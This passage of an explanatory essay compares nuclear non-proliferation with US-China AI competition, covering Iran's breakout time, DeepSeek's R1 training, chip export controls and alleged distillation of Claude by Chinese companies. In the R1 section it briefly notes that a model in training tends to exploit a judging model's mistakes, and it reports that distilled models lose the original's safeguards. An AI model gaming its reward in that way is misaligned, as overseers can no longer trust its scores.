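The superpowers had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador in August 1962 that both would be better off if none of the countries they worried about got the bomb. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them. In return they can expect help with civil nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

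The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through inspections and monitoring known as safeguards. Its inspectors check a country's uranium and plutonium against its written records, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. Safeguards are meant to detect missing material early enough for other governments to react. For a long time inspectors mostly visited sites that countries had declared, and Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme at other sites until 1991. Many countries have since given inspectors wider access.

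Safeguards were only one influence on the countries that came close to building nuclear weapons. Sweden studied them from 1945 and had the scientists and industry to build them. Its politicians were divided, its officers feared that a bomb would take money from the rest of the armed forces, and many planners expected American help in a war even though Sweden was officially neutral. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up the idea.

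South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. It wanted to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance and to withhold support for South Korea's civil reactors, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan also had a secret programme and depended on the United States for protection. The United States made Taiwan stop in the late 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States.

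Joining the treaty was not enough to restrain either government. Pressure worked because the United States could withdraw something they needed more than the bomb.

Some political scientists, including Jacques Hymans, think that few leaders ever wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to build them. If so, Kennedy's advisers mistook the ability to build a bomb for the intention. Sweden fits this view fairly well, but South Korea and Taiwan don't, since both started work in secret and one of them resumed after being caught. Weak demand probably kept the number of serious attempts small, which allowed the United States to concentrate on the few governments that did try. The treaty may also have weakened demand, because a country is less likely to want a bomb if it expects its neighbours to do without one, though nobody has found a good way to measure that effect.

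### The Iran deal and breakout time

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other countries lifted many of their sanctions. The American negotiators planned the limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. Breakout time does not include turning the uranium into a weapon, which would take at least some months more.

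The calculation is roughly:

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ enrichment work the centrifuges can do per month

Removing enriched uranium increases the enrichment work a country must still do to make a bomb, and removing centrifuges slows that work. Under the deal, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage under inspectors' seals. It also removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium for bombs.

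| | Before the deal | Under the deal | After it collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,000 | Many of newer, faster types |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | About 9,000 kg by June 2025 |
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 60 per cent |
| American estimate of breakout time | Two to three months | At least a year | About 12 days in 2023 |

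Inspectors continuously watched the enrichment plants, the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the supply of uranium ore. Iran would have needed hidden plants, workshops and ore to make material for a bomb in secret. Critics objected that the main limits expired after ten to fifteen years, and that Iran could develop better centrifuges in the meantime. Israel, which was not a party to the deal, opposed it partly for these reasons.

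President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then began to exceed them step by step. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons, which is the main reason the estimated time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb fell to days. Iran had kept its centrifuges and its experts, so it could undo its concessions within a few years.

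### Iran after two wars

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published the text of a later IAEA report, which describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran declared that agreement void in November 2025.

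European governments had meanwhile brought back United Nations sanctions. That same month, Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had warned that Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the heavy fighting died down in April. In June, India TV News' *Iran nuclear sites to face UN checks soon* (2026) reported Grossi as saying inspectors would visit the enrichment plants under an interim deal between Iran and the United States, but by November they had still not been let in. They did get into the Bushehr power station in September, the month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

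The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) notes that the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 puts Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms. The figure is precise to a tenth of a kilogram because it dates from June 2025, when inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost every day. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify it since.

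The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. Grossi said in October that he had no evidence of repairs, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the first attack began. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Outsiders can't calculate Iran's breakout time without knowing how much uranium it can still reach or how many centrifuges it can run. The strikes may have lengthened that time a good deal, but the governments that ordered them are now less able to check.

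### Conditions for restraint, and the states that got the bomb anyway

Nuclear restraint has worked best when it limited something scarce that outsiders could see. Inspectors can visit the plants that make fissile material and measure their output, and an explosion in the atmosphere is also hard to hide. Calculations on paper are much easier to conceal, and neither the moratorium nor the partial ban prohibited them.

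Other governments also need enough time to act:

time to detect a violation + time to respond < breakout time

With a year's warning over Iran, governments could have tried diplomacy and sanctions before considering force. Twelve days would hardly have been enough time for them to agree on what had happened. The Soviet Union gave even less warning when it resumed testing in 1961, but this was less dangerous for the United States, which had many times more nuclear weapons and could soon resume its own tests.

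Inspectors can help detect violations sooner, but only if the inspected country lets them in. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would reveal Soviet weakness. Iran says that the United States and Israel have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. Whether or not the findings caused the attacks, a government that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide its nuclear activities.

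Several countries built the bomb despite all this. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The treaty gave inspectors no right to search these countries for secret weapons work, and the United States had reasons to stay on good terms with them, such as Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

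The failure to stop North Korea is harder to explain by a lack of inspectors or time. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent with their evidence. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, and the freeze lasted eight years. After that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries had fourteen years' warning before the test, but an attack might have led North Korea to shell Seoul, and China would not let its neighbour collapse under sanctions.

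Any member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty by giving three months' notice. Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the country's supreme leader, has said that Iran must now consider leaving, according to the Arabic news site Lebanon24.

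## Chinese AI laboratories: their own research, people and chips

The debate over pausing AI is mostly about a few Chinese companies. They include giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). These companies learn a lot from American ones, but they also do their own research, which a pause in the United States would not directly stop.

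### How DeepSeek followed o1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and can correct mistakes along the way. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model receives rewards for good answers, and that o1 got better with more training and more time to think. But it did not publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

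Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but they still had to find out what to reward and how to keep the training from going wrong. Four months later, DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released its own reasoning model, R1.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they started from a model DeepSeek had already trained on ordinary text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. In the first version they showed it no examples of good reasoning, because they suspected human examples would limit what it tried. They also avoided using another AI model to judge its reasoning, since a model in training tends to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

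For each problem, the model produced 16 answers. The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the right answers. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. GRPO saves memory and computing power by doing without this second model.

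Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it started to check its own work. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the final R1 the researchers first trained the model on a few thousand tidied examples, then went back to trial and error.

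DeepSeek's researchers were already working in this direction before o1 appeared, and had published GRPO in early 2024. The release of o1 probably gave them a reason to put far more effort into it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the researcher Anson Ho, notes that several other companies also followed o1 within months. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted once somebody had run it. R1 looks more like the Chinese hydrogen bomb than the first Soviet atomic bomb, because DeepSeek knew that others had succeeded but had no design to copy.

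### What people dispute about R1

R1 caused a panic partly because it seemed so cheap. 80,000 Hours reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of about $6 million, but that figure covered only the final training of the underlying model and excluded earlier research.

Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that DeepSeek had made real innovations but had stayed on an existing trend, in which costs fall about fourfold a year. He also passed on an unconfirmed estimate that the company had around 50,000 chips. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's low costs.

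Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. With the compute needed for a given level of performance falling fourfold each year, a new model would need two to four times less than one that was six to twelve months older. If the guess about o1 is right, DeepSeek did better than that trend. The guess is very uncertain because OpenAI has not said which model it built o1 from.

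OpenAI also claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Amodei said he had not looked into the claim closely. Guo and colleagues write that they trained the underlying model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add AI-generated text. They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so their model may have learned from those indirectly.

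This concession matters more for the base model than for the reasoning it later learned. The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent came during trial and error, and OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that DeepSeek would most have wanted to copy. But trial and error works only if the model sometimes reaches a right answer, and Guo and colleagues think that the mathematics and code in its original training data helped it do that. Some of that material may have come from American models.

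### Methods that spread the other way

DeepSeek has also invented methods that did not follow an American example. As a language model writes, it refers back to a stored record of the earlier text, and this record takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" compresses the record, so a chip can serve more users at once or handle longer texts.

DeepSeek published this attention method along with its models, so American companies can use it freely. ChinaTalk writes that Chinese innovations spread to American laboratories, though American innovations far outnumber them. It is hard to tell which companies have adopted the method, because the leading American ones seldom publish the designs of their models and have no reason to advertise that they copied from a follower.

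### How far behind the Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's test scores. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, runs its own tests. Journalists have reported both smaller and larger gaps (e.g. Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*; Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*).

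| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best Chinese and American models since 2023 | Seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About eight months |
| Chow, July 2026 | New models from Moonshot and Alibaba, and the American frontier | "Seemingly" weeks |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Where Chinese models may be heading | Up to nine months |

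The UK's AI Security Institute found that China's leading downloadable models did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. The estimated gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

Chow's figure is the outlier. He wrote a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did about as well on published tests as American models launched between one and seven weeks earlier. Alibaba owns his newspaper and had just released one of the models in question. scaling01 looked at the same scores in a personal blog post, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and concluded that they did not prove that Kimi K3 had caught up. CAISI also assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that July and judged it probably the best downloadable model at the time of its release, but still behind the American frontier.

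Test scores can mislead because the online text used to train models often includes old test questions or close variants of them. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* raises the possibility that Chinese models cope less well than American ones with tasks they have not seen before, citing an early Chinese model, Yi, whose score fell on fresh questions, though one old model is weak evidence. CAISI, a government evaluator, can reduce the problem because it writes some of its own tests, and its figure of eight months is close to Epoch AI's average.

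Epoch AI dates models by their release. This probably understates the American lead, because Chinese companies seem to release their models quickly while American companies delay theirs. Adding the two months that ChinaTalk allows for this brings the average lag to about nine months.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader has been moving:

lag in months ≈ gap in test scores ÷ the leader's recent progress per month

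A lag measured in months can shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the follower has come no closer in ability. For example, Epoch AI found that since January 2026, models that anyone can download have been eight index points behind those that companies keep closed, on average, or about four months. This implies that the closed models were gaining about two points a month. If they had gained only one, the same eight-point gap would have been a lag of about eight months.

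### People

China trains a large share of the world's AI researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the best AI researchers did their first degrees in China. Many then go to the United States, and Qian reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers there in 2025. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

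That figure leaves out everyone who never went. 80,000 Hours says that a growing number of top researchers now stay in China to work, and DeepSeek seems to rely on such people. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, lists only addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong. These addresses don't show where the researchers studied, but the company did not need a foreign branch to build R1.

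Some prominent people have returned to China from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Returning scientists also helped many nuclear programmes. A person who has helped to build a frontier model knows which approaches failed, and that knowledge is rarely published. A handful of returnees could therefore have a disproportionate effect. Qian doubts that they would change much during a slowdown, and notes that the flow of researchers still runs mainly towards the United States.

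Pay is one reason. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, he puts the American salary at about twice the Chinese one. Qian puts Chinese pay much lower, at roughly an eighth of American pay. Qian's estimate is not limited to junior staff, as Ho's is, which may explain part of the difference.

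Chinese companies also employ fewer people. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Researchers who want to test their own ideas have another reason to prefer America, because each experiment needs chips and Chinese companies are short of them.

### Chips

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both use this estimate, which includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.

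The gap is wider in manufacturing. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. These figures are roughly consistent, since the 16-to-1 American advantage would become 48 to 1 if China had only the remaining third.

China can't easily make up the difference itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and it isn't allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories also make too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips this year. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent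 in 2027. That ratio could halve even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing so fast.

Chinese chips also lack good software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, even though the specifications of Chinese hardware are getting closer to those of Western chips.

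China's other advantages don't replace chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and that power is of little use without chips to run. China's advantage in data is doubtful, because only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train on largely the same text.

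### Buying, smuggling and renting

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits, but the government banned its sale to China in 2023. According to the estimate Amodei cited, DeepSeek had bought H800s before that ban and had also obtained some 10,000 of Nvidia's banned H100s. Amodei thought the controls could stop a company from getting a million chips but were never likely to stop it from getting tens of thousands.

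Chinese companies still buy some chips legally. In January 2026 the American government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but the Chinese government told companies to hold off to protect its own chip industry. They instead bought more than a million graphics cards, which are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have supplied other chips. One network put a made-up brand name on Nvidia's chips and smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth.

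Renting has been the main way for Chinese companies to get access to chips, because they can use chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it.

On 16 November 2026 the American government moved to close this route. Under the new rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If the servers in Malaysia held eight chips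 each, as such servers usually do, the four engineers had rented about three times that amount.

Suppliers must also ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. They now need licences to send most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A data centre can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and handing it over, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so any effect on Chinese models will come later.

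The rule may not survive in its present form. The same agency had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because that was a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the agency thought it needed a new law, which would help anyone challenging the rule in court.

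Enforcement has worked in at least one case. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

The chip shortage seems to slow Chinese companies' release of better models, though chips are only one cause of delays. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap with America may be widening. Chinese executives who want more chips have an interest in saying so, and Anthropic has an interest in quoting them.

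### Does scarcity make Chinese companies more efficient?

Many people drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. They argue that export controls may have led Chinese researchers to work more efficiently, because a company with few chips has to make the most of them. GRPO and the attention method both fit this account, since each saves memory. A poorer company may also be more willing to risk an unusual design, because a failed training run costs it less than it would cost OpenAI.

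Ho accepts much of this but doubts that it closes the gap. He argues mainly that efficiency gains help a follower catch up only if the leader does not benefit equally. If both sides adopt the same trick, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective computing power. DeepSeek publishes its tricks, so its rivals can use them.

He also argues that finding new methods takes a lot of computing power. AI companies use most of theirs for experiments, partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Some methods save more computing power as models grow, so they favour companies that can train the largest models. Ho notes that modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips.

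Learning from published work does not remove this cost. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could find the answers in papers. In 2025 their combined spending on computing was less than a tenth of Anthropic's. Even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival continued to improve its models.

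Ho's list of breakthroughs consists of famous inventions, but efficiency often comes from many small improvements that few people outside a company notice. American companies keep most of theirs secret, so nobody can fairly compare American and Chinese contributions. Ho says that his evidence is limited and that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could overturn his conclusion. He thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about what happens after that. If AI systems start to do a large part of AI research, companies with more chips can run more of these systems, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

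How much of China's progress would survive an American pause depends partly on how much of it came from copying. Based on the difference in chips, China should lag by about 13 months, but the measured lag is about seven. Copying or more efficient use of chips could explain the six-month difference. Chinese companies would keep any gains from their own efficiency if American companies stopped.

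## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the kind of copying that worries American AI companies most. A developer puts questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on its answers. Companies often use the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 American companies and government agencies accused Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models on a huge scale.

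### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The developer collects questions that call for the skill it wants, such as programming problems, and the teacher answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out. The developer throws away the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest, word by word. At each point in an answer, the student gives every possible next word a probability, and the training raises the probability of the word the teacher used:

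total penalty = the sum, over all words, of −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's word)

If the student assigns the teacher's word a probability of 0.5, the penalty for that word is about 0.7. If the probability is 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty.

Trial and error, which DeepSeek used to train R1, is much slower than distillation. If all 16 of the model's attempts at a problem were wrong, it learned nothing from that problem. A student model trained on worked answers gets a correction at every word, and somebody else has already paid for the failed attempts. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for trial-and-error training, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Distillation can therefore avoid much more expense than it could two years ago.

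DeepSeek has tried distillation on its own models. It had its most powerful model produce about 800,000 examples and trained small models on them. The newspaper cites a study in which one small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. DeepSeek owned both the teacher and student models, so nobody could object to the copying. A student model that is already close to its teacher in ability would presumably gain less than these small models did.

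Useful sets of examples can also be much smaller. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 10,750 examples in two languages. They made the examples by selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and having another OpenAI model translate them. Reuters found their paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

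A company that distills a model does not acquire the methods and infrastructure used to train it. The model's answers reveal very little about how its developer built practice environments, worked out what to reward and kept a large number of chips running together. Some researchers at Chinese companies think that AI systems able to build their own successors may need elaborate infrastructure that a company relying on distillation will not have.

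A distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it was copied from, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company also found that a distilled model can help people do dangerous things in biology or hacking even when few of the copied answers concern those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and it forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it made similar accusations against seven companies.

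| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Coding, use of software tools |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading answers |
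| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, later cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not every exchange produced a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, so it was reselling Claude as well as learning from it.

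The February disclosure gives an idea of how closely a follower can track the leader. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to that model.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants the United States to protect its lead, warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from account and network data, and in DeepSeek's case traced accounts to particular researchers, but outsiders can't inspect the data.

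In a June letter, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Most of those dates fall within the period of the September count, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

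Some support comes from the Chinese researchers themselves. In an April 2025 paper that Reuters found, Alibaba's researchers describe using two OpenAI models to write training material for smaller Qwen models. This shows that Alibaba distilled American models, but not that it used fraudulent accounts to do so. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because a model can learn to do this from web pages full of other models' answers.

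### Washington's response and Beijing's defence

In an April 2026 memo on the White House position, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, presented action against distillation as a defence of "free and fair market competition", according to a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai. The commentary argues that the United States also wants to keep access to advanced AI, and competition over it, in line with its own interests.

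In June the US president issued a memorandum telling government agencies to help companies protect their models. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

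The agencies published no evidence that readers could use to check this. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek was still releasing new models under the V3 name in December 2025, but in that case their dates are wrong.

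They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September disclosure mentions only one case of misuse involving a model of that class. The attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The disclosure covered only selected cases, so both accounts could be true.

Chinese officials have defended the technique more than they have defended the companies. When American officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called it a standard method. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. In August an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, went further and described distillation as a way to keep AI development open, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Government policy encourages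 distillation for use in factories, though the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models.

Many Chinese researchers see no ethical problem with distillation, because American companies built their own models on text they took freely from the internet. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The settlement weakens Anthropic's complaint about unauthorised copying in general, but has little bearing on the use of fake identities and stolen payment cards.

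American companies don't agree among themselves either. In July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They asked the government to deal with unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial rules, without restricting distillation in general. Meta then released a model, Muse Glimmer, and said it had used distillation throughout training.

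Companies that accuse others of distilling their models have little legal recourse. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Some Chinese developers are also unsure where the limits are and have asked their industry ministry for guidance.

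### How many months distillation saves

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the American think tank that compared the two countries' computing power, has made the most explicit estimate. ChinaTalk describes its reasoning:

1. On past trends, the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead.
2. Evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its small models suggests that distillation wins back about half of this, or 6.5 months.
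3. That leaves an expected lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI measures on average.

The agreement at the end is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because other assumptions would fit the measured lead just as well. Each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power, so the expected lead should grow with each doubling of the American advantage. An advantage of 16 is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months:

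expected lead in months ≈ 3.25 × number of doublings in the American advantage

In an undated essay, AI Futures Project puts the American advantage at only about fivefold. That is 2.3 doublings, which gives an expected lead of about seven and a half months and would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. But five is probably too low for this purpose, because the essay seems to compare the two countries as a whole, while IFP compares their leading companies. If the advantage were tenfold, distillation and everything else together would account for nearly four months.

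The rest may not be distillation either, because Chinese companies may get more out of each chip than American ones do. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, for the reasons Ho gives, and thinks that copying of all kinds shortens the American lead by slightly more than 6.5 months. But ChinaTalk also adds two months to the measured lead, which leaves less for copying to explain if chips alone predict a lead of 13 months.

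DeepSeek's experiments are also weak evidence for step 2. They measured how much small models gained in mathematics, and IFP had to infer from this how much large models gain across all kinds of tasks.

Other estimates vary. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The newspaper puts the present gap at three to six months, so by his estimate distillation may have shortened it by somewhat less than that. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had all contributed. Even Anthropic names Chinese talent as one reason the models are so close.

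The timing also gives reason to doubt that distillation was the main reason the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed. On Epoch AI's index of ability, that gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when R1 appeared. The American agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so unless large-scale distillation started well before then, most of the fall must have had other causes. By November 2025 the gap had grown again to about nine points. In a later comparison that SCSP cites, Kimi K3 was five points behind Claude Fable 5. The scores can't show whether distillation stopped the gap from growing further.

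Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for everything Chinese companies gain by copying. Distillation's own share could be much smaller.

### Can an imitator take the lead?

Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Several Chinese executives have said much the same. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance get ahead.

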